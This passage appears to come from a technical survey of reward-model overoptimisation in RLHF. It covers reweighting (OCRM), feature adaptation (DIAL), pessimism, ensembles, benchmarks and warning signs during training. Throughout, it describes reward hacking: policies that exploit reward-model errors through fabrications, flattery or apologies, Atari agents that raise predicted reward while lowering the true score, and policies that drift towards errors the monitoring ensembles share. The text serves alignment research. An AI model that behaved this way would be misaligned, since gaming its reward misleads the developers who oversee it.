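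Reweighting helps a reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere. In the earlier example, a straight-line reward model predicted 1.8 for long answers, which were worth 0 and had only 1% of the labels. If the policy now writes medium and long answers equally often, reweighting counts each labeled long answer 50 times and ignores the short ones. The line then fits medium and long answers exactly.

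Reweighting existing labels helps much less when the relevant labels are scarce. In the fabrication example with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, a comparison of the good answer with the ordinary one has a weight of 0.07, and a comparison of the good answer with the fabricated one has a weight of about 1,490. But a sample of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy has an 82% chance of containing no comparison between the good and fabricated answers, and then there is no label to which the larger weight can be applied.

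The effective number of comparisons after weighting is approximately the number of comparisons divided by the average of $w^2$, a standard approximation. Because the two responses in a pair are independent draws, this average equals $C^4$ for a single prompt, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient.

| Penalty coefficient | $C$ | What 1,000 comparisons are worth after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.7 | 110 |
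| 0.1 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 24.5 | Less than 0.01 |

Long responses make this worse, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy gives each of 50 tokens a 10% higher probability, the ratio for the whole response is about 117, and a pair of such responses has a weight of nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows. But their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so a tenfold increase in that weight requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

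The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 applies the full correction for the change in policy, and a power of 0 applies none. Lowering $\eta$ makes the estimate steadier but less representative of the current policy.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues built reweighting into a method they call off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). It runs in rounds:

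1. The policy trains against the current reward model. In the language-model experiments, each round lasted for 100,000 sampled responses.
2. The developer calculates new weights for the old comparisons and trains a new reward model on them.
3. The latest policy becomes the reference for the KL penalty, and the next round begins.

The third step is needed because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and after reweighting, that region should lie around the latest policy instead of the original one. The researchers also reset the value function, a network the learning algorithm uses to determine whether a response scored better than expected.

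They first tried OCRM on a toy problem in which an action was a pair of numbers and the reward model had only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. With OCRM and unflattened weights, the policy was close to optimal after three rounds.

In the language-model experiments, a gold model of 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses. It also judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the reference answers in each dataset. Standard training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for all but the largest policy, which used a related algorithm. The first round of OCRM is the same as standard training.

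| Task | Policy | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 3 |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 1 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 1 |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 1 |
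| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 1 |

Only the first row averages several runs, and its gain of 10.7 percentage points is large compared with their standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Every other row reports a single run, and the chat gains are small enough to be chance. Longer training does not explain the improvement in summarisation, since PPO trained on 300,000 samples, which is as many as OCRM used in three rounds and more than it used in two. OCRM added a modest amount of computing time, with one summarisation run taking 653 minutes instead of 549.

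### Does the reweighting explain the gain?

Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in all the main language-model experiments. In the fabrication example, the largest weight is about 22,000 times the smallest, but raising both to this power would leave it only 1% larger. The researchers also kept the ratio below 10 before applying the power, so no comparison could gain more than 0.23% in weight. Weights can fall slightly further than they can rise, but even a comparison that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely under the policy keeps about 90% of its weight. The new reward model was therefore trained on almost the same objective as the old one.

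Stronger weighting did not help either. Two rounds of OCRM, with powers between 0.001 and 0.03 and no cap on the ratio, had win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no trend. At 0.03, the pair just described would keep only 5% of its weight, so the weights are far from equal. All these versions beat PPO's 64.4%, but each result comes from one run.

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately on summarisation with Pythia 1B, again with one run each.

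| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference raised the win rate by 7.9 points without any change to the reward model. The gain left for the rest of the method depends on how long that version trained, which the paper does not state. If it trained for 200,000 samples, the fair comparison is with two rounds of OCRM, and only 1.1 points remain. If it trained for 300,000, 4.2 points remain. Given the spread in the repeated experiment, two single runs of the same method could easily differ by 3 or 4 points, so either remainder could be due to chance.

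Any remaining gain could come from retraining itself rather than from the importance weights. A retrained reward model probably has somewhat different random errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the old model's errors would lose some of that advantage. Testing this would require retraining the reward model in the same rounds with equal weights. Until someone runs that experiment, the results support OCRM as a complete procedure but give little evidence that importance weighting is what makes it work on language models.

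It is also unclear why moving the reference helps. PPO with a weaker penalty did not reach OCRM's score at any strength the researchers tried, which counts against the obvious explanation that moving the reference lets the policy travel further. With nearly equal weights, there is also little reason to expect the new reward model to be more accurate around the latest policy, which was the argument for moving the reference there.

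### Adapting the reward model's features

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, change how the reward model represents responses internally instead of changing the weights. Their method, DIAL, uses the old comparisons together with unlabelled responses from the current policy. A small network called a critic learns to use the reward model's features to tell which set a response came from. The reward model learns to predict the old labels while making its features for the two sets as hard to distinguish as possible. If this works, the features that separate good responses from bad ones in the old comparisons should also separate them among the current policy's responses.

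The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the coverage coefficient, it stays finite when the two distributions do not overlap. Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where each $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the reward model picks the wrong response, $W_1$ is the distance between the old and new responses, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change from one response to another.

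The responses are fixed, so training can reduce only the distance between their features. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model can do this by giving similar features to responses that deserve different scores. In the fabrication example, it could make the features of the current policy's persuasive fabrications indistinguishable from those of the good labeled answers, and so give the fabrications high scores.

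Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, such as how to kill a Python process, which sounds dangerous but is harmless. After each pass through 227 prompts, they sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. The test was narrow because the true reward was only whether the model had correctly answered or refused.

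The method helps less when the new responses are very different from the old ones. In another experiment, the reward model learned from ratings of short fragments of student arguments and then scored whole essays. Without labelled essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, only about a seventh of the way to the 0.86 achieved by training on labelled essays.

### Keeping only the nearest labels

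A simpler approach is to retrain the reward model on only the old comparisons that are most similar to the policy's current responses. This amounts to importance weighting with weights of 0 or 1, set by similarity instead of probability, so it does not require knowing which policy produced the labelled responses.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested this with GPT-2 medium, a language model with 345 million parameters. At the start of each of two training rounds, they selected 2,000 of about 75,000 old comparisons based on similarity to the policy's responses. They used four selection rules, based on similarity to the preferred response, the rejected one, or both in different combinations. A comparison whose rejected response resembles the policy's responses is useful because it can teach the reward model to penalise something the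 policy currently does.

After two rounds, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policies 53% to 59% of the time over a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random comparisons, and 41% to 55% of the time over one whose reward model was trained on 75,000. Each figure comes from 1,000 judgements, so noise in the judging alone does not explain the 59%, but the researchers report no repeated training runs. Of the selection rules, choosing by similarity to the preferred response did best in the first test (59%) and worst in the second (41%). The similarity measure captured writing style more than content, so it would not reliably find comparisons that depend on whether an answer is true.

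### The KL penalty as a limit on coverage

If refitting is not enough, the developer can restrain the policy instead. The KL penalty does this, and the formula for the optimal penalised policy shows how tightly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the same formula. Dividing it by the reference policy's probability gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,\cdot)/\beta}\big]} \le e^{B/\beta},$$

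where $B$ is the largest gap between the learned scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the reference policy wrote the labelled responses to the same prompts, $C^2$ is the average of this ratio over the optimised policy's own responses, and so

$$C(\pi^*) \le e^{B/(2\beta)}.$$

In the fabrication example, the scores run from 0.5 to 1, so $B$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, $C$ is 3.0 and its limit is 12; with $\beta = 0.05$, $C$ is 24.5 and its limit is 148.

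The developer can combine this limit with the earlier bound, $C\sqrt{L}$, to choose a penalty. In the example, $\beta$ must be at least 0.22 to guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.1 of the true reward. The resulting policy earns a true reward of 0.54. This choice is safe but gains little, since the reference policy already earns 0.52 and the best policy would earn 0.7.

The penalty depends only on how rare a response is under the reference policy, so it discourages a rare response that the reward model scores correctly as much as an equally rare one that the model overrates. A developer who knew which scores were doubtful could restrain the policy only on the responses that received them.

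### Lowering the doubtful scores

Pessimism replaces the learned reward with a cautious estimate. Suppose the developer knows a limit $u(x,y)$ on the size of the reward model's error for each response. The policy then trains on

$$r^-(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - u(x,y),$$

which is never higher than the true reward and never more than $2u$ below it.

The earlier split of regret into three brackets also works with $r^-$ in place of $\hat r$. The bracket for how much the training reward overrates the trained policy $\hat\pi$ can't be positive now, because $r^-$ never overrates anything. The middle bracket still can't be positive, because training has maximised $r^-$. Only the amount by which $r^-$ underrates the better policy $\pi_b$ remains, so

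$$V^*(\pi_b) - V^*(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[u].$$

The trained policy no longer appears on the right-hand side. The labels don't have to cover every response that optimisation might produce, because responses they leave uncertain get low scores. They still have to cover the policy that the developer hopes to match. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* notes that published guarantees for training on fixed preference data have the same form, depending on how well the data cover a target policy.

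| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Limit on the error | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these limits, the policy chooses the good answer and loses nothing. But suppose labellers had seen few good answers, so the limit on the good answer's error was 0.3. The good answer's pessimistic reward would then be 0.4, and the policy would choose the ordinary answer, losing 0.2. Pessimism avoids the trap but also misses improvements that the labels do not support.

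### Ensembles

In practice $u$ is unknown, so researchers usually estimate it from the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models like the three that RUNE trains. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami and colleagues show that one formula connects all three. They imagine an adversary who can shift belief towards the models with low scores but pays a price, measured by KL divergence, for moving away from an equal weighting. The worst the adversary can do is

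$$\tilde r = -b\,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-\hat r_j/b}\Big),$$

where $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_J$ are the models' scores and $b$ sets the price. When $b$ is very large the adversary can do nothing, and the result is the average. When $b$ approaches 0, the result is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by $2b$.

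Suppose five models score the fabricated answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all of them score the good answer 0.7.

| Price $b$ | Fabricated answer, exact formula | Fabricated answer, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (the average) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Towards 0 (the lowest score) | 0.00 | No limit |

When the scores are averaged, the policy prefers the fabrication. At $b = 0.5$, a low score for the fabrication from a single model is enough to make the policy prefer the good answer. The variance penalty is easy to calculate, but at $b = 0.1$ it gives a score lower than any of the five models gave. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models, and Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical relative error at 71%. They suggest setting $b$ equal to the KL penalty's coefficient by default, but this proposal is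 theoretical and works only if the spread of the scores reflects the real uncertainty.

The models' scores also need a common zero point before they can be compared, because preference comparisons leave each model's zero point arbitrary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts from each score the model's average score on labelled responses to the same prompt, then takes the lowest result across the models.

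### How far do ensembles help?

Averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much is left. If each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

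If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, and each model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one model, the paper's upper bound on how much the chosen response is overrated is 0.37, excluding any offset common to every response. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 lower this bound to 0.29, and infinitely many lower it to 0.26. Five independent models would lower it to 0.17.

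Errors that all the models share also go undetected, as they did when disagreement was used to choose questions. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is unavoidable. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. If all five models overrate the fabricated answer by the same amount, the estimated $u$ is 0 and the pessimistic guarantee fails.

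Shared errors are likely because the models usually learn from the same comparisons. Afrin and Shihab's summary of earlier experiments is consistent with this. They report that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, most of all when their members already differ before reward-model training begins. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that policies could still exploit errors common to every member. Hahami and colleagues report that, in the same study, taking the lowest score could do worse than averaging the scores if the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

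Some ensembles save compute by sharing most of their network, which limits how much the members can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with separate small adapters throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their final layer.

The most worrying result for pessimism dates from 2022, when Gleave and Irving found that the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' error. A penalty based on such an estimate lowers some correct scores and leaves some wrong ones unchanged. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable way to delay overoptimisation, but they can't show that a high score can be trusted.

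A penalty based on features can catch some of the errors that an ensemble misses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a response with features $h$ in proportion to

$$\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary among the starting policy's responses. The penalty is large for a combination of features that those responses rarely show, whether or not several reward models would disagree about it. In the earlier driving example, a penalty of this kind, calculated from the labelled clips of empty roads, would make the agent avoid pedestrians simply because they are unfamiliar. But it would also make the agent avoid an unfamiliar shortcut that was perfectly safe, and it could not respond to pedestrians at all if the features left them out.

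### A response unlike any that people judged

When the policy can produce a response unlike any in the labelled data, none of these methods can determine how good that response is. Suppose the best familiar response is worth 0.7. An unfamiliar one might be worth 1 or 0, and the old labels are consistent with both. Any training method gives the same policy in both cases because it starts from the same data.

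Suppose this policy gives the unfamiliar response with probability $p$ and the familiar one otherwise. Relative to the best choice, it loses $0.3(1-p)$ if the unfamiliar response is worth 1 and $0.7p$ if it is worth 0. A pessimistic policy sets $p$ to 0 and risks losing 0.3, while an optimistic one sets $p$ to 1 and risks losing 0.7. Setting $p = 0.3$ loses 0.21 in either case, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. A single reliable label on the unfamiliar response would reduce the loss to zero.

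## How can one tell whether the reward model is accurate where the policy goes?

Held-out comparisons measure accuracy only on the labelled distribution. In the fabrication example, even 100,000 held-out pairs would include only about 200 with the fabricated answer. To find out whether the scores are right where the policy goes, a developer has to examine what an optimised policy does.

### Fresh labels on the optimised policy's responses

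The most direct test is to sample pairs of responses from the trained policy, ask people which response in each pair is better, and count how often the reward model agrees. Suppose it agrees on 140 of 200 pairs, or 70%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. This rules out guessing. It also shows a drop in accuracy if the reward model got 80% on a large held-out set, but not if it got 75%. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points on either side would take about 2,000 pairs.

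Agreement of 70% between the reward model and a person's labels may be as good as anyone could expect. People disagree with one another, especially about responses of similar quality, and a trained policy's responses to one prompt are often alike. The developer can ask a second person to label the same pairs. If the two people agree on 72% of them, the reward model matches the first person's labels about as well as the second person does.

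If the policy always gives the same answer, the developer can learn nothing from pairs of its own responses and should compare its answers with the reference policy's instead. In the fabrication example with almost no KL penalty, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the optimised policy's answer in about 124 of 200 such pairs. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the true rewards, they will prefer it in only about 75. The difference is about seven standard errors, so with 200 of these labels the developer can easily detect an error that is barely noticeable in 100,000 held-out pairs.

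A small sample can miss rare failures. If people find no fabrications in 200 responses, the policy could still fabricate in up to about 1.5% of its responses, at 95% confidence. An average can also hide errors among high-scoring responses, where Anthropic's 2022 reward model was unreliable. It therefore makes sense to label extra responses from among those that score highest.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how much the source of the test pairs matters. They trained five reward models on response pairs that came from a public dataset for some prompts and from the policy for the others. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

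| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the dataset's pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested only on the dataset's pairs would choose the first reward model, which was the worst of the five on the policy's own responses. These responses came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how accuracy changed during it. The developer would also need about 700 labeled pairs for each reward model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 58.7% and 66.0%, or possibly fewer if both models score the same pairs.

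Developers often save money by using a stronger language model as the judge. Afrin and Shihab show that this can make a reward model look worse than it is. Suppose the reward model's errors have a variance of 0.01, and the judge makes independent errors with a variance of 0.03. The reward model's errors will then appear to have a variance of 0.04. With two such judges, whose errors are also independent of each other, the developer can measure the reward model's errors against each judge and calculate the covariance of the two sets of measurements. The covariance is the correct 0.01, because the judges' own errors cancel on average. The judges should work in different ways; for example, one could be a program that verifies answers and the other a language model. A judge that shares the reward model's mistakes will make it look better than it is.

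The developer should also compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite Landesberg's 2026 audit of 5,000 prompts, in which the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how well the judge could pick the best of four responses. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a policy choose between responses to one prompt.

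### Training a new policy on the frozen reward model

Labels on one trained policy's behaviour may not show how accurate the reward model will be on the next policy's behaviour. A developer can test this by freezing the finished reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring the new policy's true reward.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran this test on nine games. They first trained each reward model together with an agent, using human demonstrations and 6,800 simulated comparisons. They then froze the best reward model for each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside the reward models, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and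 Private Eye they did much worse, because they found behaviour that greatly raised the predicted reward while lowering the true score.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting labels, since on-policy labels could otherwise correct an exploit. In Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, rewards learned from simulated comparisons matched the true score reasonably well on a successful agent's own play, so checking only that agent's behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

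*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) investigated why a reward model that works for one policy can fail another. It calls the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because that policy supplies the clips for labelling, and it calls the new policy the relearner. The main experiment trained a simulated cheetah to run. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds, and the researchers varied only the sampler's total training time, from 1 million to 8 million steps. They trained ten reward models for each setting and five relearners for each reward model.

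Samplers that trained for longer ran better, but their relearners ran worse. With 8 million steps, the sampler trained for 160,000 steps per round and became good early, so most of the labelled clips showed fast running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered slow, medium-speed and fast running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to fast running and had too few labels on how a cheetah gets from flailing to running. The sampler had already passed that stage, but a relearner starts with random movements and needs useful scores to get through it. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents had the opposite problem, because all their labels covered unskilled play.

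The second experiment shows a different cause. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms connected by a narrow doorway. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the outer room had few labels, and the network sometimes scored a spot there higher than anywhere in the inner room. This did the sampler little harm because it rarely went there. But the researchers had computed the relearner's policy to be nearly optimal for the learned reward, so the relearner headed for the overrated spot.

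Averaging five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, eliminated these failures, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. If one network scores a spot in the outer room 12 and the other four score it 0, the average is only 2.4, well below a correct score of 10 in the inner room. The ensemble made almost no difference to the samplers, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit.

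These environments are small and simple, and it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same causes. In another grid world, longer sampler training did not hurt relearners, although it increased the distance between the learned and true rewards on a general measure. The researchers tested the ensemble only in the two-room environment, where the ensemble's networks made different mistakes from one another. Reward models for language often share their errors.

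The original policy may still be good even if the reward model fails the retraining test. A developer who needs only that policy, in the same environment, can keep it and discard the reward model. The test matters if the developer wants to restart training, switch to another algorithm or reuse the reward model later. With language models, the new policy normally starts from the reference policy, whose responses the labels usually cover. The cheetah's problem is therefore probably less likely if the developer keeps the early labels. The new policy can still find different exploits, and people have to judge its responses because there is no true reward to compare against. Several training runs are better than one, since relearners in the two-room experiment varied so much.

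### What benchmarks predict

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known correct answers. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts. In most of its tests, the reward model has to give the one correct response a higher score than three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The benchmark predicts best-of-$n$ results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same language model. The correlation across the reward models between benchmark score and average performance on seven tasks was 0.87. Picking the best of 16 doesn't move the policy far from its usual responses, since the coverage coefficient is at most 2.9 by the earlier formula.

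Results from reinforcement learning with PPO differed because they also depended on how well the reward model matched the policy. The policy, Tulu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table groups the 17 reward models used to train it and gives the range of results for each group.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts, decent or good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
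| Tulu base, matching prompts, weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, but above about 50, a higher score made no visible difference for reward models whose base model matched the policy's. The three reward models with the highest scores were the best at picking responses, but they were the ones whose base model did not match the policy's. Four other sets of benchmark scores showed a similar pattern.

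The researchers recommend a reward model from the same family as the policy, but the evidence comes from only one policy and three mismatched reward models. The mismatch was also subtler than it may appear, because Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint, so the results don't show whether further training made the policy worse.

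A benchmark also predicts a policy's results better when it matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained a Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models, built on various base models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and results after training, and suggested that a reward model's worst performance may be more informative than its average. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that it predicts results better than other benchmarks on tasks where users want different things, for both best-of-$n$ and PPO.

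Even so, reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models used as reward models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, that scored about equally well on standard benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily with both, but the policy trained with the smaller model kept improving, while the performance of the policy trained with the larger one collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length much more stable and produced better results. Higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better policies in that study.

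Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the accuracy measure in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. A wrong ranking does little harm if the worse response scores below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less likely. Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5, and the reward model gives a bad answer 0.3 and a better one 0.2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the "harm-aware" version does not. Low scores for mediocre answers can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on those answers before it finds better ones.

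The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the results with a gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but in the main experiments the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the starting policy rarely produces did not consistently help. The theory behind that weighting covers only limited training. To keep the effect of wrongly scored responses on the policy within a given limit, their probability must be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so a rare fabrication can be harmless at first and disastrous later.

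### Accuracy is not enough

Part of the reason that benchmarks predict best-of-$n$ better is that best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure these distances by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$V_\pi(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

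where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, training has little reason to favour one over another. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

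The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. Suppose one policy gives answers A and B equally often, another gives C and D equally often, and the reward model scores the four answers 0, 1, 0.50 and 0.51. Even if the ranking is perfect, the variance is 0.25 for the first policy and 0.000025 for the second. The minimum training time is about 22 times longer for the second policy, if everything else in the bound is equal. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise both variances a hundredfold, so reward models can be meaningfully compared only when their scores are on a common scale.

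To test this, Razin and colleagues used the five reward models described above and made a sixth by compressing the gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. During the first few epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

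After one epoch, the improvement in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's pairs. Its correlation with the average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of pairs was 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the researchers deliberately gave the most accurate one a low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

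A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies, and no single reward model was best for every policy. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise to match. A developer can check the variance without human labels by using the reward model to score several responses to each prompt. This check can reveal that training will be slow, but not whether the policy will improve in the right direction.

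### Warning signs during training

Developers can't collect new labels after every update, so they watch signals that are easier to obtain. The most common is the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a policy can exploit a simple habit such as flattery with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, and training raises this to 100% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is then $\log 20$, about 3 nats for a whole response. The survey notes that serious overoptimisation also occurs under strict KL limits. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers that are equally rare under the reference policy.

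Ensemble disagreement can be misleading in another way. The next table shows what Afrin and Shihab's formulas give for five reward models, each with an error variance of 1.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average score's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Here the models disagree least when their average is least reliable. A sudden rise in disagreement during training is still worth investigating.

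A third kind of signal detects unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses the same feature distance as in its penalty to detect outliers among the policy's responses, and proposes stopping training early when there are too many outliers. Like the penalty, this signal can count good but unusual responses against the policy. It also misses responses that look familiar but get the wrong score.

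*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for warning signs in the policy's internal activity instead. In one case, the reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy's activity on eight overoptimised responses differed clearly from its activity on eight normal ones. Sixteen responses are too few to show how often a detector based on this difference would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The activity for the same response also changed during training, so a detector fitted early might need refitting later.

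Stress tests check for particular exploits. The survey describes a method that makes controlled changes to the policy's responses during training and measures the effect on the score. If deleting an unnecessary apology lowers the score sharply, the reward model is probably rewarding the apology. This can expose a problem that KL divergence and disagreement both miss, but only if someone thinks to test the feature responsible.

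A signal can also become less reliable when developers use it to guide training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that using a signal as a penalty or a stopping rule puts it under optimisation pressure too. For example, if a policy is penalised when the reward models in an ensemble disagree, it may move towards errors that they all share. Developers therefore need some fresh human labels at fixed intervals, even when no signal looks alarming. They can add these labels to the reward model's training data afterwards, but they will need a new set for the next policy.
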